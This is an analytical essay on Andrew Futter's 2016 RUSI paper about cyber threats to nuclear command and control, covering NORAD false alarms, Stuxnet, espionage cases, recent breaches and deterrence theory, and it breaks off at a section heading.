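# Andrew Futter's 2016 RUSI paper on cyber threats and nuclear command and control

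## Nuclear command and computer failures before July 2016

Andrew Futter's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* is a research paper of some forty pages on what hacking and computer failure mean for states with nuclear weapons. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published it in July 2016, when Futter was a senior lecturer at the University of Leicester. He mainly argues that cyber threats worsen the old problems of controlling nuclear weapons rather than replace them. He uses "cyber" broadly, for anything that attacks, disrupts or exploits computers, networks, software and hardware, or the people who work with them. He also counts badly written software as part of the problem, so he relies heavily on cases in which nuclear command systems went wrong without being hacked.

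### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of its nuclear weapons. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the American system after a run of false alarms. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. In 1980 the data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for spotting submarine missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The other sensors sent data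 only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the result.

Officers then interpreted the data in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" whenever a sensor picked up something odd. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. The whole sequence had to fit within a missile's flight time, which was about thirty minutes for a Soviet land-based missile and could be much less for one launched from a submarine. If the president chose to strike, the order would go out in code to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who would check that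 it was genuine before acting.

Futter lists several safeguards along this chain. Permissive Action Links are locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. The two-person rule stops anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. Redundancy means spare computers and communication lines. "Dual phenomenology" requires that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, such as radar and heat-sensing satellites, both detect an attack before anyone treats it as real.

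None of these removes what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma in the 1992 article that Futter takes as his starting point. Leaders want their weapons always to work when ordered (positive control) and never to go off without an order (negative control), but a measure that strengthens one often weakens the other. A coded lock can stop a thief or a rogue crew from using a weapon, but it also makes the weapon useless if the code cannot get through in wartime. Missiles that can leave their silos within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground, but they leave less time to discover that a warning is false. This is why Futter worries most about launch on warning, a posture in which a state can fire after it detects incoming missiles and before they land.

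Hart and Goldwater recorded that until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so that the aircraft could escape before missiles hit their bases. After that month's false alarms, the officer was under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first. This made a needless alert less likely but left the bombers slightly less time to escape.

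### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Futter dates his first case to October 1979. He writes that NORAD's computers indicated that a submarine had launched a missile off the west coast, the United States declared "a low-level state of nuclear war", and nuclear missiles across the country went on alert. According to Futter, a technician had caused the false alarm by accidentally loading a war-game training tape.

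The official records describe two incidents. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, dates a false report of a submarine-launched missile to 3 October 1979 and the test data incident to 9 November. Hart and Goldwater give the same dates.

On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, was on the conference call at four in the morning. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memorandum written that day, puts the predicted impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. He found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered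 bringing in the defence secretary but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

In the much larger incident of 9 November, simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers, and the display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data first appeared.

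Futter's account therefore combines the month and the single missile of one incident with the tape of the other. He cites a 1980 article by William Broad in *Science*, and the two events may have been confused there or in the retelling. His description of the alert is a more serious problem. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear force. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, ten fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post did take off, the latter without the president. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, and the Archive's overview of 1979 and 1980 mentions alert actions by missile forces without giving a date. Even so, a secret report to the president is better evidence for that day than a press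 account.

The story of the wrong tape is also doubtful. The Archive calls it a distortion and says engineers were testing the computers with attack-simulation software, which crossed into the live display in a way that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could replicate. Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March the computer of a radar under test took a simulated target for a real one, and that on 6 March an operator in Australia, following a wrong instruction, set a switch that sent test data out as real. Staff recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. NORAD eventually got a separate test site, which cost $16 million.

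A faulty 46-cent chip caused the failures of June 1980. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and shortly afterwards 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, records 2,020 missiles on the same screen after six minutes and 200 at the Pentagon after twelve. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

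Officers realised within minutes that the data were false because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts' screens showed different figures. It still took 33 minutes to stand the bomber crews down. On 6 June, NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and triggered a second false alarm. A software patch added after the first alarm did not catch it, and the crews started their engines again.

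Futter places these false indications at NORAD, but they never appeared on NORAD's own screen, which received its data by a different route. NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else. The repairs therefore gave NORAD a screen for outgoing messages and changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack. Hart and Goldwater were impressed by the officers but left open whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray false data had arrived just before it.

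### The missiles that dropped out of contact in 2010

Futter's most recent case involves a failure of control rather than a false warning. In October 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles after a circuit card in a computer came loose. The fault was evident because the missiles stopped reporting, but Futter does not describe how the Air Force restored contact or how long that took. He suggests that the missiles could have been open to an unauthorised launch, citing the journalist Eric Schlosser and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to take missiles off high alert. This is informed opinion, with much less evidence behind it than the accounts of the 1979 and 1980 incidents, for which investigators traced the June 1980 fault to a component and the defence secretary's reports are public.

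All of these cases are American. Futter concedes that data for other nuclear-armed states are very limited and says we should assume that similar accidents have happened there. His assumption is reasonable, but it is only a guess.

### Normal accidents

Futter ties the cases together with a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Some systems have so many interacting parts that their designers cannot foresee every combination of faults, and are so tightly linked that one fault spreads before people can step in. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he argued that they will happen now and then however careful the staff are. Nuclear command seems to fit this description well. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in NORAD's warning system. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in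 1993 and remarked that, if the theory is right, it is surprising that there has been no accidental nuclear war.

Hart and Goldwater came close to taking that absence as evidence against the theory. In their view, the system as a whole had worked in June 1980 because people caught the machines' errors. Brown had told Carter much the same after the November alarm. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan's reply is that the timing was lucky. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles in the same hour, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers.

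GAO's auditors objected on different grounds, calling the November and June failures preventable. They blamed faulty procedures and missing checks on outgoing messages, which better engineering could fix. But the errors of March 1980 arose in ways that nobody had yet guarded against, roughly as Perrow would predict. The record supports the modest claim that complex warning systems keep failing in new ways, but it does not show that one of those failures must eventually end in a launch. Futter needs only the modest claim to argue next that a hacker could often deliberately cause the kinds of failure that have already happened by accident.

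### Earlier warnings, and Futter's own sources

In *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control* (2009), Jason Fritz used public sources to argue that terrorists might find it easier to break into a command centre than to build a bomb. They could fake or cause an attack by one nuclear power and leave another to retaliate. Fritz thought closed networks were still vulnerable because a careless employee could carry in a virus on a storage device. He also pointed to evidence that hackers had tried to get into a radio system the US Navy once used to send launch approval to submarines. That evidence concerns attempted access rather than a forged order, and most of his argument is about what would be feasible.

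The warning with the most official weight came in January 2013 from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Futter quotes it as saying that American nuclear weapons "may be vulnerable to highly sophisticated cyberattacks". His footnote cites a news item in *Arms Control Today*, not the Board's report, so the wording may be the magazine's. Either way, the quotation does not identify a confirmed vulnerability in a specific system. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said he was confident that there was no significant vulnerability, but admitted in another interview that "we don't know what we don't know".

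In April 2015 a commission of Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, asked whether intruders could fake an attack warning, or get past firewalls and air gaps (physical separation from outside networks) and send launch orders to crews or to the weapons themselves. The commission wanted American and Russian missiles taken off high alert. Futter (2015) discussed the proposal two months later in *Cyber threats and the challenge of de-alerting US and Russian nuclear forces*. He wrote that the two countries could launch up to 1,800 warheads within minutes and that the case for slowing them down was persuasive. But he did not expect it to happen, because a government that fears hackers might disable some of its weapons has a reason to keep several kinds, many of them on alert. In September 2015 he returned to the subject in a brief for the Deep Cuts arms control project. *New Publication*,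 a notice from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, gives his view that a launch caused by hackers had become a "disturbingly real" possibility. In the RUSI paper he is calmer, and ranks such a launch as the least likely outcome.

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the research as part of a larger project on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. The people Futter thanks for comments include Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who had warned about Trident. The paper draws mostly on books, journal articles, official reports and a good deal of journalism. Futter also interviewed experts and officials, some confidentially, and cites these interviews mainly in the footnotes.

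Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what insiders worry about, and they can point to matters that no public document covers. Several experts told Futter that some nuclear-armed states rely on foreign hardware and software in their weapons and command systems. But he names neither the experts nor the states, and readers cannot tell whether the experts had seen the equipment or only heard about it. He also does not say how many interviews he conducted or list his questions, so readers cannot tell how many people disagreed. One former senior official told him that Western attempts to undermine Soviet strategic systems through computers were already widespread in the 1980s, and that many of those systems could have been compromised on order. This would be historically important if true, but it comes from one anonymous source, and there is no declassified memorandum to check it against,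 as there is for the date of the NORAD tape.

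## What the July 2016 paper says hackers could do to nuclear systems

Nuclear command systems are almost certainly cut off from the internet, so a study of internet attacks alone would reveal little about them. Futter uses the widest of three common meanings of "cyber". The narrowest covers breaking into or disrupting computers through a network. A wider one adds other kinds of information warfare, such as deception and perhaps electronic jamming. The widest treats computers as part of the setting for all national security today, which lets him include the employee who carries an infected memory stick into a secure building, the programmer who writes faulty code and the officer who believes a false display.

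### Accident, attack and suspicion

Futter sorts the threats with seven pairs of terms. Four of them cover whether an attack is aimed at nuclear forces or society in general, whether it targets machines or people, whether it works by physical damage or through software, and whether it is carried out from far away or close by. The other three matter more to his argument. The first separates faults already present in a system from deliberate attacks, though he notes that hackers mainly get in through such faults. The second separates direct attacks on nuclear systems from indirect ones on the information those systems depend on. If a hacker fed a president false radar data, the president could order a mistaken launch even though every lock and launch crew worked perfectly. The third separates a system that someone has compromised from one whose owners only fear it has been. A government that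 cannot rule out sabotage may act as though it had happened.

This broad definition is useful for finding weak points, including possible causes of accidents, but less useful for judging how often hackers have succeeded. Futter lists the destruction of a warning satellite as a physical cyber attack, so a missile fired at a satellite would count as a cyber weapon. His evidence of sabotage includes vacuum pumps that the United States and Israel altered to break down in Iran, and explosives that an Iranian politician accused Siemens of hiding in equipment, neither of which required hacking.

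The remedies also differ. Testing can find bugs, and guards and staff screening can keep out intruders, but these measures do little to help a government that no longer trusts its own computers. Futter warns against focusing too narrowly or too broadly, but he does not say what would count as too broad.

### Enabling and disabling attacks

Futter divides the attacks into two types. In an enabling attack, which undermines negative control, hackers try to cause a nuclear launch or explosion. They might break into a weapon's controls, send false launch orders, or make a warning system report missiles that do not exist. In a disabling attack, which undermines positive control, they try to stop nuclear weapons or the systems around them from working as expected, for instance by sabotaging the weapons or by cutting communications so that orders never arrive. Futter also counts stealing information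 about how a system works as disabling, presumably because an enemy who understands a system is better placed to defeat it.

Futter expects states to use cyber attacks to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than to trigger a launch. A government that tricked a nuclear-armed enemy into launching would probably be the target, while one that disabled the enemy's missiles might hope to escape retaliation. He hopes that no rational government would risk even disabling them unless its situation was already dire. American planning at the time fits his expectation. Futter (2016) wrote in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* that same month that senior US defence officials were considering cyber attacks on enemy missiles and command systems to stop missiles before launch.

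Terrorists have no nuclear forces of their own, so a group that wanted a nuclear explosion might try to set off somebody else's weapons. Futter thinks they would most likely try to provoke a crisis or a miscalculation. This is an argument about motive, and terrorists are less likely than states to have the ability. Futter says sabotage and destruction are much more likely to be the work of states, and he cites no terrorist group that has tried to cause a launch by hacking. An attack meant only to disable systems could also provoke a crisis, because a government whose radars suddenly went dark might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike.

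Futter ranks espionage as the most likely danger, sabotage as more worrying, and a launch or explosion caused by hackers as the least likely and the worst. He gives no probabilities. Earlier in the paper he writes of a "real growing likelihood" that hackers could initiate nuclear use, disable weapons or deceive sensors. That is compatible with the ranking, since a very small risk can grow and still be very small, but quoting only the earlier passage would make the paper sound more alarming than it is.

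### From accident to attack

Futter relies on a remark by the computer scientist Peter Neumann to link past failures to future attacks: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." Someone able to tamper with NORAD's computer could presumably have caused the false alarms of June 1980 on purpose. But a hacker who only reproduced the fault would also have reproduced the clues that exposed it, which were sensors that reported no attack and screens that didn't match. To fool the officers, the hacker would have needed to fake data from satellites and radars at the same time, and make it consistent and plausible as an attack.

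Unlike a broken chip, an intruder can study the checks in advance and choose his moment, such as a crisis in which officers half expect an attack. Even so, Neumann's remark supports Futter's fears about disabling attacks much better than his fears about enabling ones. A hacker does not need to fake a convincing attack to make a government doubt its warning system, since a few unexplained false alarms might be enough.

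### Fifteen cases of espionage

The paper's evidence is strongest for spying. Futter lists fifteen cases from 1986 into the 2010s, though some entries cover a series of intrusions. Nine had targets that were wholly or partly American. Two concern the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The others involve Iran, Syria, British submarine contractors, and an Indian nuclear research centre from which an American teenager took passwords and emails.

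In the earliest case, the "Cuckoo's Egg" of 1986, systems administrator Clifford Stoll discovered that someone had broken into many American research and military computers. The intruder was Markus Hess, a German hacker looking for information on nuclear weapons and on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Hess was later found to be working for the KGB. He did not have to enter the United States, and Futter thinks the main change in nuclear espionage is that spies can now copy far more information at far less personal risk.

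Even a separate network can be breached. Futter writes that in 2008 an infected memory stick left in a car park led to a breach of classified American military networks. The malware, agent.btz, contained a beacon that would have let its makers extract data in bulk. The American response was called Operation Buckshot Yankee. Citing a single secondary account, Futter says Russia "purportedly" designed the malware to steal military secrets. He also reports that in 2006 Israel's Mossad planted a program on a senior Syrian official's computer and learned the extent of a suspected nuclear weapons programme, which led to an air raid in 2007.

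The table groups the cases under four purposes: obtaining sensitive information, learning how to defeat a weapon (as in the thefts of American and Israeli missile defence data), stealing designs that could help another country build its own weapons, and preparing for sabotage. The victim usually cannot tell which of these is happening, because intrusions with different aims look much the same at first and a spy already inside a system may later damage it.

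One of the most serious thefts in Futter's table may not have involved hacking. He writes that the Cox Report revealed China's theft of American nuclear secrets, especially the design of the W88 thermonuclear warhead, but he does not describe anyone breaking into a computer. He dates the report, by a committee of the House of Representatives, to 1998 in the text and May 1999 in a footnote. Without this case, the table still shows persistent attempts to steal nuclear secrets through computers. In Futter's account, none of the fifteen entries involves an intruder reaching the systems that carry launch orders. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments are reluctant to admit such intrusions.

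### The Syrian radar and Stuxnet

In 2007 Israeli F-15 and F-16 aircraft, which are not built to evade radar, crossed Syria's air defences undetected and bombed the suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar. Futter uses the raid to explain spoofing, which means feeding a sensor, computer or operator false information that passes as real. Ordinary jamming floods a radar with noise, so its operators know that something is wrong. In the account he follows, a program called Suter instead gave the Israelis access to the air-defence network, where they could see what the Syrian sensors detected and then manipulate the sensors to hide the approaching aircraft.

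This story comes from the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, the technology site *The Register* and a popular book on cyber war, not from an official account or a technical investigation. Futter at first writes that the use of Suter is "alleged", that the program "reportedly" hacked the network, and that how it worked "remains unclear". Two pages later he writes, without these qualifications, that the operation "demonstrated the vulnerabilities of early warning and communications". That goes a little too far. Even if the reports are right, the target was an air-defence system, not a nuclear warning network. The Israelis also hid a real attack, which is a form of disabling attack, whereas the usual fear about nuclear spoofing is that officers will mistake a false attack for a real one.

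As a small example of a false report, Futter describes how hackers took over an Israeli military Twitter account in July 2014 and announced that rockets had hit the nuclear facility at Dimona, causing a radiation catastrophe. This kind of deception is easy, but it targets the public and doesn't affect the sensors that generals rely on.

Stuxnet, a family of computer worms that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, is much firmer evidence. The plant had an air gap, and Futter reports the common view that an employee probably carried the worm across it unknowingly on a memory stick. The attackers first spent a long time spying on the plant and mapping its systems. One of the people behind the operation said they hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. In 2016 Stuxnet was the only publicly known cyber attack to have directly damaged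 a nuclear facility.

Futter's count of the "zero-day" flaws used by the worm is wrong, or at least unsupported. He writes that the worm is believed to have relied on five of these flaws, which are not yet known to those who could repair them. His footnote cites a post by the security company Symantec whose title refers to "three additional" zero-days, which implies one found earlier and four in all. The difference does not affect his argument, because even one such flaw would get past defences designed for known ones.

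Stuxnet shows that outsiders can cross an air gap, damage machinery and make the damage look like a fault. This makes it more plausible that hackers could sabotage a weapon or a communications link. It is less informative about whether they could cause a launch, which requires a president's order and a crew's authentication. Stuxnet did not have to get past either to damage centrifuges at an enrichment plant.

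### Old wires and new networks

If hackers get in through software and connections, a system with less of both should be safer. General Kehler of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2013 that much of the command system was a legacy system, in some cases with lines running directly from one point to another, which made it hard for an outsider to attack. A former British official told Futter in a confidential interview that the British firing chain was protected "precisely because it is so outdated".

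Modernisation can make nuclear systems more vulnerable to hackers. New computers are faster and do more, but their longer programs contain more bugs, and each added connection is another possible way in. Futter notes that the United States was already moving towards more "internet like" command systems, and calls modernisation "a double-edged sword". Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, later described nuclear command, control and communications as increasingly dependent on digital technology, adopted for efficiency.

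However, age is a poor form of security. The 46-cent chip of 1980 and the loose circuit card of 2010 caused failures without hackers being involved, and old parts become harder to replace. Isolation also offers little protection against an insider. Chatham House's later report, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, adds that the first nuclear systems date from a time when designers gave little thought to malicious attacks on computers. An old system may be obscure but still not be built to resist someone who understands it. Futter partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that states must not let nuclear systems "simply erode". He wants new equipment that is no more complicated than necessary. That is sensible, but it gives engineers little help in deciding which functions to leave out, and the armed forces usually have a reason for wanting each of them.

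### AI and the cost of an attack

Near the start of the paper, Futter gives Stuxnet as a reason for calm, because even this highly sophisticated worm did limited damage, killed nobody, and took many years and considerable expertise to perfect. Ten years later, it looks less certain that such an attack would need so much time and expertise. DiMolfetta's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (*Defense One*, July 2026) reported that researchers had found AI being used to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

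Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, covered the same change in its 2026 annual review. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Milmo (2026) quotes a forecast from the review in *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*. The agency thinks it highly likely that by 2028 someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, which includes defence, power and hospitals.

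Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in November that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed old weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long and attackers could now find on an enormous scale. Horne did not claim that AI had created new kinds of attack. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, so part of the evidence so far is of faster discovery and repair.

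None of these sources describes an attack on a nuclear command system. AI makes it easier to find flaws and write code, but the makers of Stuxnet also needed detailed knowledge of the plant they targeted and a way across its air gap. If the programming becomes easy, that inside knowledge may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Espionage, which Futter ranks as the most likely danger and the least alarming, would then matter more than it did in 2016.

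### The breaches of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, hackers used a zero-day flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains American warheads. The Department of Energy, its parent, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems. The armed forces run the nuclear command network, and the department did not report that the hackers had reached it.

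The second breach was at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Reuters first reported it on 27 November 2026, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Its sources said staff had found the intrusion in the previous month or so while upgrading the system. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the "control plane", from which administrators manage everything on the platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations and another that combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything.

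A single anonymous source told the Associated Press that the hackers had got in early in the year, but that the breach was a "minor nuisance" and had affected no classified or mission-critical systems, according to ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that account. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), she asked how well the Air Force was protecting its classified systems if hackers could get at the rest so easily. She and Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, thought the hackers had probably not needed AI.

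No published report says that the Cloud One hackers reached nuclear command systems, or even the radar application. If both anonymous accounts are right, the intruders were inside for months before anyone noticed, on a platform whose managers had boasted in 2023 of a "100% success rate" against break-in attempts. The discovery then made other repairs harder, because a block on updates to applications already on the platform left staff unable to fix a new batch of serious flaws, according to The Straits Times. The Air Force has declined to discuss the condition of specific systems, so outsiders cannot check how far the damage went.

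## Crises, deterrence and arms control from 2016 to 2026

Futter expects hacking to do the most harm during a crisis between nuclear powers. A government that found hackers in its warning or command systems at such a time might have to act within hours, before it knew how far they had got or who had sent them. The US Air Force, by contrast, found the Cloud One breach in peacetime and has had weeks to investigate it.

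### How hacking could make a crisis worse

Futter names five effects, building on a list by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala. The simplest is broken communications. If hackers cut or flood the links between commanders and their forces, the commanders lose control of some weapons and begin to doubt the links that still work.

Doubt of this kind creates pressure to act early. In Cimbala's example, a government that suddenly discovers gaps in its warning system attacks first instead of waiting to see whether it can still retaliate. It may also stop looking for alternatives to force. Governments in a crisis usually escalate in visible steps, such as moving bombers or sending submarines to sea, so that the other side can see what is coming and back down. Hacking can make these signals harder to read. Futter is particularly concerned about the steps between conventional and nuclear war.

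False perceptions could come from a faked missile warning or from a "false flag" attack, which a third party stages to look like another state's work. A terrorist group might attack Indian command networks and leave evidence pointing to Pakistan. The remaining effect is fear of surprise attack, which Futter mentions in one sentence without explanation. Presumably, a government that thinks hackers could secretly blind its radars can no longer trust them when they show no attack. When Futter restated the argument that November in *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age* (2016), he treated this fear as part of false perceptions.

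Futter cites a 2013 Israeli war game to show how quickly such effects could build up. In the game, a regional conflict involving cyber attacks brought the United States and Russia to the brink of war. A war game shows only how some players behaved in an invented scenario, and later research mostly points the other way. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews studies of real cyber operations, war games and survey experiments. They suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them, perhaps because hacking provokes less emotion than open force. But most of this research is about hacking in general, and Schneider complains that much of the writing on nuclear forces rests on guesses about how leaders would react.

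### The cyber-nuclear security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to its rival, whose response leaves both less safe. Lindsay describes how this could happen with nuclear command. A state breaks into a rival's system to spy, perhaps only to confirm that the rival's weapons work as claimed. The rival discovers the intrusion, cannot tell whether it was spying or preparation for sabotage, and assumes it was the latter. Such a discovery in peacetime makes the next crisis more dangerous, and during a crisis it may lead the rival to strike first.

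Futter thinks such fears could start a move towards "mutually unassured destruction", though he says only that this is "not inconceivable". He cites the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig for the idea. Under the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other could destroy it even after suffering a nuclear attack. In the unassured version, governments would no longer be certain that they could always threaten retaliation. In his Arms Control Today article that summer, Futter thought it highly unlikely that the United States could or would hack an enemy's nuclear forces to prepare a disarming first strike, but he expected China and Russia to worry about it anyway.

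Futter thinks the United States and China are the most likely to face this dilemma. American war plans included cyber attacks on the networks that guide Chinese weapons to their targets, and China is thought to run some of its nuclear and conventional forces through shared command systems. An American cyber attack meant to stop conventional missiles could therefore cut off nuclear ones too, and Chinese leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. He thinks this risk could weaken China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

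Futter's evidence for the shared systems is thin. The RUSI paper cites a 2009 article, and in *Arms Control Today* he calls the sharing "rumored". He adds in a footnote that the United States would probably share parts of its own command network by 2020. Schneider quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton, who warns that Chinese or Russian attacks on shared American systems could be just as dangerous.

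The United States and Russia have by far the largest nuclear arsenals and keep several hundred land-based missiles on high alert, which leaves little time to expose a faked warning. Futter adds that fear of hacking makes both countries less willing to cut their arsenals. NATO declared in 2014 that its promise of collective defence also covers cyber attacks, but it was unclear how serious an attack would have to be to qualify.

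New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) identifies Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. Futter was right that arms control would get harder, but there is little sign that hacking was the reason.

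### An attack that has to stay secret

The crises Futter describes go wrong mainly because of confusion and panic. Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) explains how calm, sensible leaders could also end up at war.

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state loses little by showing an enemy its nuclear missiles, as the Soviet Union did in its Red Square parades, because the enemy cannot stop them all. A cyber attack on nuclear command, however, usually works only while the victim does not know about it, since a victim who finds out can repair the flaw or switch to another system. They call this the "cyber commitment problem" and conclude that cyber attacks are more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent. After a successful attack, the attacker knows that the victim's deterrent is damaged but cannot reveal this, while the victim goes on making threats that it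 may be unable to carry out.

An example with made-up numbers shows the result. Two states are in a dispute over something worth 50 to the attacker, and nuclear retaliation would cause the attacker a loss of 100. The attacker has secretly damaged the victim's command system, but the victim still believes its retaliation is 90% sure to work. It calculates that the attacker's expected loss from pressing on is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is more than the 50 at stake, so it stands firm and expects the attacker to back down. The attacker knows that the chance of retaliation is only 30%, which makes its expected loss 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it presses on.

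Each side has reasoned correctly from what it knows. If the attacker tried to avoid a war by revealing the damage, the victim could repair it, and the chance of retaliation would return to 90%.

The outcome depends heavily on the values assumed for the stake and the loss from retaliation. The attacker presses on whenever the chance of retaliation is lower than the stake divided by that loss, which here is 50%. If the loss were 1,000, as it might be if several cities were destroyed over a disputed island, the attacker would back down unless the chance was below 5%. Hackers could hardly be that sure of disabling a large arsenal spread across submarines, silos and aircraft. They might be more confident against a small one, and Gartzke and Lindsay see the most danger when a strong cyber power confronts a much weaker state, as with the United States and North Korea. A real attacker would not know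 the true chance of retaliation and would have to trust its own hackers, and Lindsay warns that an attacker may overrate its success.

A victim that discovers a cyberattack on its nuclear forces but cannot repair the damage in time may see how weak its position is and compromise, or it may use its weapons before it loses more of them. A victim that repairs the damage regains its deterrent but now knows that its rival was preparing to disarm it. Gartzke and Lindsay consider undiscovered attacks more dangerous than discovered ones, though they think the added risk of nuclear war is slight. In 2019 Lindsay listed 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation. He rated four as plausible and called the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous of the 21.

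### Nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack

If defences against hackers are unreliable, a government may want to deter attacks by threatening more damaging retaliation. The Defense Science Board proposed in 2013 that the United States deter cyber attacks with offensive cyber weapons and some protected conventional forces, "anchored with U.S. nuclear weapons". Two former officials, Richard Clarke and Steven Andreasen, replied in the *Washington Post* that the United States should rule out nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks.

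Elbridge Colby, then a defence analyst, called that a mistake in *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*, published in The National Interest. He argued that if China or Russia knew the United States would never answer even a massive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, they would have a strong incentive to coerce it with such attacks.

Futter sees some logic in threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks but thinks the threat would do more harm than good. Nobody had yet died as a direct result of a cyber attack, so a nuclear reply would be disproportionate, and enemies who understood that would not believe the threat. The victim might also be unsure whom to punish. Futter cites the analyst Timothy Farnsworth, who adds that the policy would give other countries a new reason to want nuclear weapons. Futter and Colby disagree less than they seem to, because Colby was arguing about whether to rule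 the option out and Futter about whether to rely on it. Futter accepts that nuclear weapons could have a role if cyber attacks became much more destructive.

American policy has moved towards Colby's view. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These included attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The passage does not mention hacking, but Lindsay read the review as suggesting that nuclear threats could limit the severity of cyber attacks. The Biden administration's 2022 review still relied on nuclear weapons to deter a narrow range of very serious attacks besides nuclear ones.

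Colby is now the under secretary of war for policy. Perry World House quotes him as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in wars between great powers. He was talking about limited nuclear use and did not promise a nuclear response to hacking, but there is no sign that the United States has ruled one out.

### Hacking missiles before launch

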